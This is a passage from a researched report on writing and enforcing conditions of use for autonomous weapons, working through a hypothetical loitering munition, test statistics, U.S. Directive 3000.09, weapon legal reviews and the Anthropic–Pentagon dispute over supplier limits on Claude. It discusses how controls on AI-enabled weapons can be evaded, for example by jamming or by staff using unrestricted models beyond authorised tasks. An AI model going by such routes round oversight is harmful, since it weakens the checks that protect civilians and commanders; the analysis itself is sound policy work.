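They expect the records for individual weapons to stay mostly confidential. States have a strong reason to insist on this, since an enemy who knew which conditions make a munition break off its attack could try to create them. For example, if a munition turns back when satellite reception is poor, a cheap jammer protects a tank about as well as armour does.

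### What makes a condition usable

Stumborg and colleagues collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They worded the questions so that buyers could turn each one into a contract requirement and commanders could use them as a checklist before an operation. A crew about to launch would need a far shorter list. Each condition on it must be observable in time and have a threshold, a margin and a named person or device to check it.

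The margin is the part that writers most easily forget. Suppose the munition flies at 400 metres and testers found that it performs well with a cloud base as low as 450 metres. The weather report may be wrong by 50 metres, and on a bad day the cloud sinks by 2.5 metres a minute. If $m$ is the lowest tested value, $e$ the measurement error, $r$ the rate of change and $\tau$ the time for which the check has to stay valid, the limit should be

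$$L = m + e + r\tau = 450 + 50 + 2.5 \times 40 = 600 \text{ metres.}$$

By the same reasoning, the specification sketched for the munition at the start was faulty. It forbade civilian traffic within 300 metres of the target but accepted a surveillance feed up to ten minutes old. A car at 60 km/h covers 300 metres in 18 seconds and could cross the whole search box in ten minutes, so the check was useless, even though the threshold was fine. With a live picture that arrives 4 seconds late and a dive that takes 8 seconds, the same car moves 200 metres before impact. Adding 50 metres for flying fragments and 50 for errors in locating the car justifies the original 300 metres.

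*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British transport-innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, adds that a reasonable domain contains only conditions that people can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. Many military conditions would fail this test. Urban roads in daylight pass because anyone can look up where the roads are and when the sun sets, but motorways on which nobody overtakes fail because another driver may overtake at any moment. A munition has two points of commitment, launch and the start of the dive. The terrain and the height of the sun are predictable at launch and can be checked then, but traffic is predictable only for the seconds that the dive takes, so it needs a separate check just before the dive.

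Writers also have to pick the right variable. Osborne and Hawkins advise engineers to directly monitor what causes the failure, such as a blocked lens or a loss of grip, instead of the rain behind it. For the munition, this would mean measuring how clearly the ground shows in its camera images. But planners deciding tonight on tomorrow's attack have only a forecast, so a specification needs both a visibility forecast for planning and a direct measurement for the flight.

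### Permitted unless forbidden, or the reverse

A writer can list the permitted conditions and exclude all others, or list the forbidden ones and allow all others. Engineers call these "restrictive" and "permissive" definitions, but the labels are easy to confuse. Connected Places Catapult swaps them at one point in its paper, so the plain descriptions are safer.

For a weapon, a list of what is permitted is clearly a better default than a list of what is forbidden, because it excludes things that nobody thought of. Suppose the vocabulary for targets contains tanks, personnel carriers, lorries and ambulances, and the munition meets an armoured tractor that a farmer uses to clear mines. If the document permits only tanks, the tractor is excluded. If the document forbids lorries and ambulances, the tractor's status is undefined, and the crew or the software has to guess. ASAM notes that a blank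 document would forbid everything if it were a permitted list, and permit everything in the vocabulary if it were a forbidden list.

It makes the tractor an unlawful choice, but the recogniser may still mistake the tractor for a tank. It also doesn't prevent errors when the vocabulary changes. If a new edition moves some personnel carriers into the class "tanks", a document that permits tanks will permit more than its writer meant, even though its wording is the same. Connected Places Catapult recommends tying each document to a single version of its vocabulary and having software show the user every change of meaning when the document moves to a newer version.

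Some exceptions are still worth writing out. "Tracked vehicles with turrets, except those under a white flag or a medical emblem" is shorter than a complete list of the remaining vehicles, and it makes readers more likely to notice the exception.

### Fog, snow and the corners of the box

A list of separate thresholds permits every combination of values within the limits. A system rarely works in all of those combinations, because two difficulties it can handle separately can make it fail when they occur together.

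Suppose the recogniser can detect a vehicle reliably only if the vehicle differs from the ground by at least 20% in brightness. In clear air over dark soil, the difference is 60%. Fog alone halves it to 30%, as does snow on the ground and the vehicle, so the recogniser still works in either condition. Fog and snow together reduce the difference to 15%, and the munition can no longer detect the vehicle reliably, even though the fog and the snow are each within their permitted limits.

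Combinations of conditions and faults can also leave a robot without a working backup. Osborne and Hawkins describe a robot that needs its infrared camera when the lamps have failed and the light is at 11 lux or less, roughly that of a dim corridor. If the camera fails too, the robot is effectively blind. When they tested sensors for their own office delivery robot, no single sensor detected a cardboard box, a swivel chair and a transparent container in every kind of light, so the permitted conditions depended on which sensors were working.

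They conclude that engineers have to analyse three things together: the environment, what the system can do by itself, and the scenarios in which it does so. Their method starts with a coarse description of each and adds detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters. This keeps the description short enough to use. However, they have demonstrated the method on only one robot, in an office, whereas a military system will face an enemy who looks for variables that the analysts left out.

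The simplest remedy is a linked condition, like ISO's lower speed limit in rain. The munition could have a stricter visibility limit when there is snow on the ground. Each link makes the document harder to read, as Connected Places Catapult warns, so a writer has to choose between a complicated document that permits most of the safe combinations and a simple one that permits fewer. The simple one is usually better for a crew under fire, so "no autonomous attacks in snow" might be the wiser rule.

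### A full specification for one munition

The table sets out a specification for the vehicle-hunting munition. All the figures are invented. The first five rows are controls on the weapon, the next rows concern the environment, and the last row is a control through human–machine interaction.

| Condition | Limit | Margin | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tracked vehicles with turrets, of three named models; no medical emblem or sign of surrender | Leaves out personnel carriers, whose hulls some armies use for ambulances | Targeting officer loads the target list before launch |
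| Software | Version 4.2 of the recogniser | None: any other version is outside | Launch computer, before launch |
| Area | One box of 4 by 6 km | Munition turns back 500 m before the edge | Navigation software, every second |
| Duration | 40 minutes from launch | Battery lasts 55 minutes | Munition's clock |
| Strikes | One per munition, three in the box, then a review of the results | Caps the damage from faults that nobody listed | Commander, after each strike |
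| Terrain | Open farmland, tree cover below 5% | Tests reached 10% | Intelligence staff, from images less than a week old |
| Light | Sun at least 15° above the horizon | Tests reached 10° | Planner, from an almanac |
| Cloud base | At least 600 m | Tests reached 450 m | Weather officer, at launch |
| Visibility | At least 4 km, or 8 km with snow on the ground | Tests reached 3 km and 6 km | Munition's camera software, throughout the flight |
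| Satellite navigation | Position error below 10 m | Tests reached 20 m | Munition's receiver, every second |
| Civilians | No person or civilian vehicle seen within 300 m of the target as the dive begins | 200 m for movement, 50 m for fragments, 50 m for location error | Operator, on a live picture from a surveillance drone |
| Deception | No report in the past 72 hours of decoys or altered vehicles of the named models | An unconfirmed report counts | Intelligence officer, before launch and on any new report |
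| Supervision | One operator for at most two munitions, picture delay below 4 seconds | Tests covered three munitions per operator | Launch supervisor, throughout the flight |

The stopping rule is the same as in the earlier sketch, except that the munition does not launch if a pre-launch check fails or is missing.

Some of the rows conflict with each other. The row on civilians requires a live picture, so a munition that loses its link must break off its attack, but resistance to jamming was one of the reasons for wanting autonomy. A brigade could do without the live picture if it had another way to keep the road empty, but it rarely has one.

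Osborne and Hawkins would add a middle state between normal operation and stopping, which they call a reduced domain, where the system continues under tighter restrictions. In haze, the munition might keep searching but leave the choice of vehicle to the operator. They also recommend separate thresholds for leaving and returning, so that a passing cloud doesn't make a system switch back and forth. The munition might lose its autonomy when visibility drops below 4 kilometres and regain it only above 5.

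### What the evidence would cost

Each figure in the margin column stands for a set of tests. To see how many, let a trial be one realistic attack run, and let a failure be a strike on the wrong object. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want to claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence need this chance to be no more than 5% when $p$ is 1%:

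$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so they need 299 runs with no failures. One failure raises the number to 473.

Those 299 runs cover only one set of conditions. Suppose six factors matter (visibility, light, ground cover, traffic, jamming and the target's appearance) and each has three levels, such as good, medium and poor. There are $3^6 = 729$ combinations, and testing each 299 times would take 217,971 runs. At 100 runs a day, that would take about six years.

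Even this much testing would give some wrong results. If the failure rate were exactly 1% in every combination, about 36 of the 729 would pass by luck. Good munitions would also often fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a munition would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2,800.

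Testers who want only an average don't have to test like this. They can draw 299 runs at random from the mix of conditions the brigade expects and make a claim about the whole mix. But the system could then fail every time in a rare combination of conditions without anyone noticing, and the enemy may be able to make that combination common.

Pairwise coverage is a compromise from software testing in which testers choose combinations so that every pair of levels from any two factors appears at least once. Six factors make 15 pairs of factors, each with 9 pairs of levels, or 135 in all. Each combination contains 15 of these, and 12 well-chosen combinations cover them all, which reduces the number of runs to 3,588. This assumes that problems come from one factor or from two together. Pairwise coverage would catch a problem caused by poor visibility with snow, but it could easily miss Osborne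 and Hawkins's blind robot, which requires darkness, failed lamps and a failed camera at once. Any three factors have 27 combinations of levels, and the 12 chosen combinations can include at most 12 of them. Covering all the triples would take at least 27 combinations, or more than 8,000 runs.

Simulation makes 218,000 runs practical, and it lets testers create jamming or crowds that they could not safely arrange on a range. The results are reliable only if the simulated picture contains whatever the recogniser depends on. If the simulator draws haze too smoothly, for example, more runs will make the estimate more precise but no less wrong. Real flights at a sample of the same points can reveal such errors, but only at those points. Simulation is probably most trustworthy for finding weak spots to check with real flights, because testers learn less from a simulated success than from a simulated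 failure.

Narrower limits are the most direct response. If the state authorises the munition only in good light, over bare ground, without jamming and against unaltered vehicles, two factors still vary, and testing their 9 combinations takes 2,691 runs. This approach assumes that somebody can check the four fixed conditions on the day, and that commanders will accept being able to use the munition less often. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, all four hold one-sixteenth of the time.

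An armed force with a limited budget should start with narrow limits, search for weak spots in simulation, and fly most of its real tests near those limits. ISO asks for testing inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, to confirm, for instance, that a vehicle does not start automated driving where it shouldn't. Testers of the munition should try to launch it in fog and see whether the launch computer blocks the launch.

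### Limits that resist measurement

The condition people most want to write, "no civilians present", is nearly unusable because nobody can observe an absence. The table therefore uses "seen". Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone is within 300 metres of the target, and the surveillance drone would spot that person 90% of the time. If the drone sees no one, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If it would spot the person only half the time, perhaps because people there are indoors or under trees, the chance falls only to 11%. The condition means little unless it also specifies the sensor and what that sensor tends to miss.

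Connected Places Catapult makes a related distinction between the rules for a road ("cycling not permitted") and what people do on it, and warns that neither reliably indicates the other. An order to evacuate is also a rule, and in the fictional convoy attack some civilians drive through the area despite the advice to leave. More civilians may be driving the commercial lorries, and a search of the surroundings would not count them.

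An enemy may also change the appearance of his vehicles in response to the munition, which would soon make a limit based on appearance out of date. It is better to let the permission lapse after a fixed period unless somebody compares recent pictures of enemy vehicles with the test images. The munition will miss tanks that no longer look like tanks, which puts the brigade at risk. It may also mistake civilian vans for tanks if local drivers start fitting steel cages over them as protection from drones. The staff who watch for changes should therefore look at civilian vehicles as well as military ones, which the table's row on deception doesn't require.

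Munitions that coordinate with each other in a swarm have to be tested together, because one can change the environment in which another operates. Smoke from the first strike, for example, affects the conditions for the second but won't appear in a weather report. Conn and colleagues warn that an error in one component can spread to others, and that this gets harder to trace as the number of components grows. Twenty munitions have 190 pairs that might interfere with each other. Even with no interference and a failure rate of 1% each, twenty strikes have an 18% chance of at least one failure, so a limit on strikes has to apply to the whole group. The size of the group is also a condition of use, because a test with five munitions gives little evidence of how fifty will behave.

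### Models with no single design environment

Permitted conditions are hardest to write down for general-purpose language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to answer almost any request. Military staff might use one to translate intercepted radio messages, summarise reports or propose targets. For such a model, $D$ is either unlimited or unspecified. The rough counterpart in the driving standards is level 5, a vehicle that can drive anywhere, for which ISO treats the domain as unlimited. But the person writing the limits cannot derive any from an unlimited domain.

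The method of factors and levels fails here too. People can list the things that make a road hard to see and measure most of them, but nobody has a comparable list for what makes a report hard to summarise, or an instrument that shows when a question is outside the tested range.

An armed force could authorise individual tasks instead of the model as a whole. ASAM insists that each automated feature of a car has exactly one design domain, though a car may have several features. Similarly, the force could treat "translating radio messages from one named language for an analyst who also reads it" as a feature, with its own test set and input limits. A random sample of 299 past messages would support a claim about the average error rate on similar messages. Nobody can make such a claim for the model as a whole. The supplier's terms may further narrow the list of tasks.

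The weakness of this approach is that the same text box accepts every task. An analyst who has just had a message translated can ask which of the places it mentions is worth attacking, and nothing in the model marks where the authorised task ended. The limit has to be in the software around the model, such as a form that accepts only an intercepted message and returns only a translation, or in the rules about who may act on the output. Boulanin and colleagues would call the first a control on parameters of use and the second a control through human–machine interaction. A translation-only form gives up much of what made a general-purpose model attractive, and staff with the unrestricted version on another screen will be tempted to use it.

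## National rules that tie approval to an environment

Written limits on where a weapon may be used bind a military unit only if a rule makes permission to use the weapon depend on them. The most detailed public rule of this kind is probably the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023), which covers autonomy in weapons. It is an internal order, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

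The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander could satisfy the requirement by choosing the search area, the hour and the class of target, then letting the munition select the vehicle. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot, as people often assume. The directive also explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved, which is hard to reconcile with a defence official's claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

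If nobody has to approve the individual strike, a great deal depends on the conditions under which officials approve the weapon.

### Testing, stopping and senior review

The directive's testing clause covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For the loitering munition, a tester would have to play the enemy. The tester would drape nets over the tanks, drive them among lorries and switch on a jammer halfway through the attack, then change tactics after watching the first few runs.

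The clause doesn't say how well a system must perform to be approved. The directive makes one of the department's under secretaries responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding risk by never firing. This is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the directive doesn't say whether one wrong strike in a hundred is acceptable, or who must find it acceptable.

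The directive requires a weapon to keep to its intended constraints, or else stop or get operator input. This rule has two gaps. First, the constraints are the ones that fit "commander and operator intentions", so if a commander intends too large an area, a weapon that searches all of it still complies. Second, the weapon has to detect when it can no longer comply. It can do that for time and place with a clock and a satellite receiver, but a recogniser that fails in haze may still give high confidence scores. Once the enemy jams the radio link, the munition can't get operator input, so it has to stop.

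Combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and approval. This duty is weaker than the rule $A \subseteq D \cap T$, because "consistent with" is looser than "inside".

Autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the first review, the officials examine the design, the test plans and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they verify the test results, the training, the legal review and the arrangements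 for monitoring the weapon in use.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people. A Patriot battery like those in Iraq in 2003 would probably be exempt, which would put the best-documented failures of automated target classification in a class of weapon that does not need senior review. The exemption exists because a crew under missile attack has few alternatives to automation. Exempt weapons still go through the tests and the monitoring.

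The exemption is itself a condition of use, because combatant commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exempt role without specific approval. For example, a commander who wants a ship's automatic anti-missile gun to select lorries ashore as targets needs approval from the three officials.

### When a new environment needs a new approval

A modified weapon needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved, so that it falls outside the scope of the previous approval.

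This clause is the kind of revision rule that a conditions-of-use specification needs. If the munition is assumed to have passed the senior review for use over farmland, how the clause applies to it is clear in some cases but not in others.

| What happens | What differs | Is a new senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix a small fault in the recogniser | Algorithms, slightly | Probably not, though the fix needs testing |
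| Engineers replace the recogniser with a new network | Algorithms | Probably |
| The army has the software adjusted to attack lorries | Target set | Yes |
| The army adds a thermal camera for fighting in towns | Operational environment | Yes |
| A brigade sends the unmodified munition into a town | Operational environment | Unclear |
| The enemy welds cages onto its tanks | Countermeasures | Unclear if nobody modifies the munition |

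The unclear cases arise because the clause refers to "modified versions" and, in a parallel passage, to a "variant". Read literally, neither term covers an unmodified munition, even if the brigade sends it somewhere very different. But the test in the directive's flow chart is whether the system is "not substantially different from what was previously approved", and a munition intended for towns looks different from one the officials approved for farmland. The second reading fits the purpose of the clause better, because a recogniser can fail in a new place without any change to its code, though a service in a hurry could still defend the literal one.

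Even on the first reading, the brigade isn't free to go ahead, because the commander must still respect the testing and approval, and the service that owns the munition must monitor whether a change in the operational environment calls for more tests. But on that reading, the three senior officials might never hear about the town.

How strict the clause is in practice also depends on who decides that a difference is substantial and how broadly the original approval was drafted. An expert working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks, so the organisation that wants the weapon makes the first judgement. If the reviewers approved the munition for "land operations", almost no environment on land falls outside the scope. The clause would be much easier to apply if the approval included a table of limits on terrain, light and visibility.

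### The urgent-need waiver

Under the U.S. Department of Defense text, any of the senior reviewers may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirements for senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only those requirements. The duty to test the weapon still applies, as do the rule on stopping or asking the operator, the services' duty to obtain a legal review and the commander's duty to respect the testing. The waiver removes a second review by officials outside the programme, including their check that a monitoring regime exists before the weapon reaches the troops.

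The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver, or require tighter limits in exchange, such as a smaller search area until the missing review is complete. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

The waiver covers development and fielding, and it has to come from the department's second most senior civilian, so it would not help a crew that has a minute to decide whether to launch in untested haze. The directive has no procedure for a single departure from the tested conditions. A commander who thinks a departure is justified must either argue that it is still "consistent with" the testing or break the rule.

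### What has changed since 2023

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules, though perhaps not for long. The secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, but this does not make the change public.

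The memorandum is mainly about faster adoption. It sets only general requirements for the update, namely deliberate adoption of AI and respect for the chain of command. It also calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions". An update could therefore keep, tighten or drop the re-approval clause and still comply.

Other military guidance already assumes more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved without announcement in April 2026. The doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It warns that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges that this raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.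 A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is compatible with the doctrine, because the passage on autonomy comes from a chapter about the future.

The directive relies heavily on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks weapons under realistic conditions. The office sets standards for collecting data after fielding, directs how much retesting a change requires, and helps to monitor whether a new environment calls for more tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half its staff. The directive's wording did not change, but the cuts probably weakened the clauses that deal with changing conditions, because much of the retesting happens "as directed" by this office and a smaller staff will direct less of it.

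A survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, suggests that monitoring was already patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the answers from officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on six had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment. Those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, so they had probably not planned for it. The office that teaches the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons, and its questions concerned a 2021 memo, not Directive 3000.09.

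The department's rules for counter-drone weapons show its approach to approvals most clearly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must issue interim or time-limited approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

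Parts of the memo fit well with conditions of use. A time-limited approval lapses unless somebody renews it, and a repeat review of an unchanged system in an unchanged use wastes effort. A more worrying provision says that where another service has already cleared a system or a use, commanders who face "the same threat" must get the benefit of its paperwork. The same drone can threaten a desert outpost and a city airport, but a defence that scatters fragments or jams radio signals will do far more harm at the airport. The memo would be safer if it required the environment to match as well as the threat.

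The new organisations for autonomous warfare may also change who does the testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate bill that would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority. The testers would know the equipment well, but they would work for the commander who wants to field it. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that Hegseth plans a similar command by October 2027, though its support in Congress was uncertain in December.

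### Legal reviews with conditions attached

Most of Directive 3000.09 concerns whether a weapon works well enough. Lawyers separately assess whether using it would be lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Australia and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon.

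No reviewer can consider every circumstance, because somebody can use almost any weapon unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner with an ordinary rifle. The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol therefore limits the review to the normal use that the state expects at the time, which lawyers usually call "normal or expected use". Location hardly affects the review of a rifle, but it matters for the munition because the reviewer asks, among other things, whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. They may be able to do so over open farmland but not in a town full of delivery vans.

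The reviewer's conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the description of the expected use. If the army describes daytime attacks on armour in open country, the reviewer will look at test results for those conditions and may find nothing wrong. That finding doesn't cover towns, even if everyone in the programme expects the munition to be used there. A careful reviewer would ask for the operational plans as well as the brochure, and would treat any use the army can easily foresee as expected, even if the army didn't mention it.

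The words "some or all" give the reviewer more options than yes and no. The reviewer can find the munition lawful on condition that the army:

- keeps it out of towns;
- sets a maximum flight time, so that the commander's information about civilians stays fresh;
- trains operators to recognise the conditions in which the recogniser failed;
- returns it for review if the software, the targets or the expected environment changes.

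If $L$ stands for the conditions in which the reviewer found the munition lawful, the authorised conditions have to satisfy

$$A \subseteq D \cap T \cap L.$$

The commander still has to apply the law to each attack, because a road inside $L$ can fill with refugees.

A condition in a legal opinion can protect people only if it reaches the person who launches the munition. The reviewer usually advises an official, who accepts the condition and passes it to the programme office. Staff there put it into the manual and the training course, planners carry it into the rules of engagement, and a legal adviser at headquarters reminds the commander of it. If the condition had a 90% chance of surviving each of five such steps intact, it would reach the crew intact 59% of the time. States also keep most weapon reviews confidential, so someone further down the chain may be unable to check the original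 wording. The Patriot operators in 2003 didn't know about weaknesses that testers had already found, and a legal condition can get lost in the same way.

In 2019, Australia described to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons a "system of control" in which legal review is one layer, along with design, testing, training and the rules for an operation. This makes sense for learned software, since no single review can anticipate everything that will matter in use. The drawback is that the people responsible for one layer may rely on another to address a risk. A reviewer may approve a munition because the rules of engagement will keep it out of towns, while the people writing those rules assume that the review covered its use in towns.

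Conditions are less likely to get lost if the launch computer can enforce them. The army could load town boundaries into the munition's navigation software, so that a crew could not select a search box containing a town. Software can enforce limits on place and time this way, but a person still has to apply a condition such as "only where few civilians are present".

### The British approach

In November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Joint Service Publications (JSPs) contain rules and guidance for the whole ministry. JSP 936 covers all of the ministry's AI, including software that proposes targets or schedules repairs, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. It makes senior officers responsible for the use of AI in their parts of the ministry and requires them to manage each system's ethical risks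 throughout its life.

That breadth closes a gap in the American rules, because a program that suggests targets to a human can cause as many deaths as one that strikes them. But rules that cover everything from spreadsheets to missiles can't be very specific about any one environment. For weapons, the American list of five changes gives officials more specific guidance. British policy also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase ties the human role to the setting, as a conditions-of-use specification would, but doesn't specify which role suits a particular setting, such as a canal bridge in low light.

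### Limits set by a supplier

Companies also attach conditions. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the general-purpose Claude language models, refused to let the Pentagon, which was already using the models, use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the dispute began in negotiations over a $200 million contract. Anthropic wanted to keep these two restrictions, but the Pentagon rejected any limits imposed by a contractor, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on "all lawful uses".

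Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters report in The Daily Record. The company objects to domestic surveillance on the grounds of rights. The government replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. It also argued that Anthropic's restrictions created uncertainty about how the Pentagon could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation.

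In the reported arguments, the two sides mostly addressed different questions. Anthropic argued that the technology isn't ready, while the government argued that a supplier shouldn't decide whether it is. A state could accept both arguments, agreeing that no current language model should select targets but still wanting its own testers to make that finding.

After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. It made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each one in a different court.

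In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled against it on 27 August, calling the decision "illegal and baseless". PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, explains in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) that the statute in this case defines a supply-chain risk largely by an adversary's malicious conduct. The statute in the second case covers "any person" able to deny or disrupt a system or manipulate its operation.

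That difference helped the government on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. But Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and they found it reasonable for the department to fear that the company might use them to block work the department considers authorised. According to PJ Media, the dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate".

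The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal. According to the latest reports, the California ruling in Anthropic's favour, made under a different law, remained in force. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to select targets.

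Anthropic's limit on weapons is much broader than the munition's table because it excludes a type of use in every environment, even empty desert. But a general-purpose model has no design environment on which to base narrower limits, so its supplier may prefer to exclude the use altogether.

The dispute also mixed two things that a supplier can do: state what it built and tested the product for, and keep the power to stop other uses. The first is indispensable, because nobody else knows $D$ as well. The second is harder to defend once troops depend on the product. A commander knows before launch that a munition will break off if visibility falls below the limit in its specification, but a model that declines a task its user thought was permitted may surprise the user in the middle of an operation. Yet both parties know the limits in a contract from the start, and the buyer can go elsewhere.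 Judge Lin made a similar point in March when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude".

The White House's June memorandum favours the buyer. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modification would also suit someone who wanted stricter conditions of use, because if a supplier replaced version 4.2 of the munition's recogniser without telling the government, the munition would leave its tested conditions without anyone in the brigade noticing.

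The part about disabling systems removes a safeguard, and the remaining safeguards depend on the department's own rules. Directive 3000.09 would apply to a weapon built around Claude, but not to Claude when analysts use it to summarise intelligence or propose targets. For those uses, the directive does not replace the limits that a supplier gives up.

### Who should set, waive and enforce the conditions

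One argument for letting commanders set the conditions is that they know the battlefield. An official in Washington doesn't know that the fog lifts from the canal at nine, or that the only alternative to the munition is unguided artillery. Commanders are also accountable. The June memorandum keeps them responsible for lawful use, and the defence official who spoke to NOTUS placed that responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for a decision that somebody else makes. Delay can also kill, because a base under drone attack has to go without the defence under review until the review ends.

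Those are good reasons to let commanders choose when and where to use a weapon within its tested conditions, but weaker reasons to let them decide what those conditions are. Commanders can know the canal well without knowing how a neural network reacts to haze. They can be punished for a bad guess after the strike, but that doesn't supply the missing test. A commander with a convoy in view is also badly placed to judge the evidence calmly, because the consequences of holding fire are obvious and the chance of a recognition error is not.

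Independent approval corrects for this, because testers outside the programme gain nothing from a favourable result. But independent reviewers have a bias towards delay, since they may lose their careers for approving a faulty weapon and rarely hear about the soldiers that a delayed weapon would have saved. The counter-drone memo addresses that bias by requiring signed explanations of refusals. It would be fairer to require them for approvals as well, so that an official who extends a weapon to a new environment has to name the tests that support the decision.

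Both sides presumably want what Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads U.S. Special Operations Command, describes in Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He accepts that AI may one day determine what to hit, but adds that people must have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it". Commanders can decide where they intend it, but that confidence has to come from tests that somebody else ran.

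The people who know a system's limits should probably have the authority to set them. Independent testers and legal reviewers would set the outer limits on use, which the commander could narrow at will but not widen. The supplier would have to disclose what it designed the system for and report every change to the system. It could refuse to sell for a given use, but it would have no hidden means of stopping a system already in the field.

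Waivers are the hardest part, because the people with the best evidence are seldom available when the decision has to be made. An armed force could settle some exceptions beforehand, such as letting a divisional commander authorise launches in light haze when the alternative is unguided artillery and live imagery shows no civilians nearby. A senior official outside the operation would decide on any others. Each waiver should expire on a fixed date and trigger a report. The June memorandum already sets such terms for agencies that want to keep a contract with a company they should have dropped. They may do so for at most a year and must report the exception within 30 days. Oddly, that is more paperwork than the Pentagon's directive requires for fielding an autonomous weapon without senior review.

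Enforcement should not depend on the person who wrote the waiver either. The launch computer can reject an expired approval or the wrong software version, and an inspector from outside the unit can compare its flight logs with the authorised conditions. A commander who overrides a limit in an emergency may well have been right to do so, and the logs would let someone check that decision afterwards.

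## Detecting that conditions have changed

Flight logs can show afterwards whether a munition stayed within its authorised conditions. To stop it in time, somebody or something has to notice the change while it is still in the air. There are four ways to do this:

- Instruments measure a condition directly, such as visibility, position or the delay on a radio link.
- Software compares the camera's pictures with the training data and flags unfamiliar ones, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection.
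- Staff or software track how often the recogniser turns out to be wrong.
- People watch the area, read intelligence reports and talk to those who know the place.

The table applies these checks to six things that could go wrong during the convoy attack.

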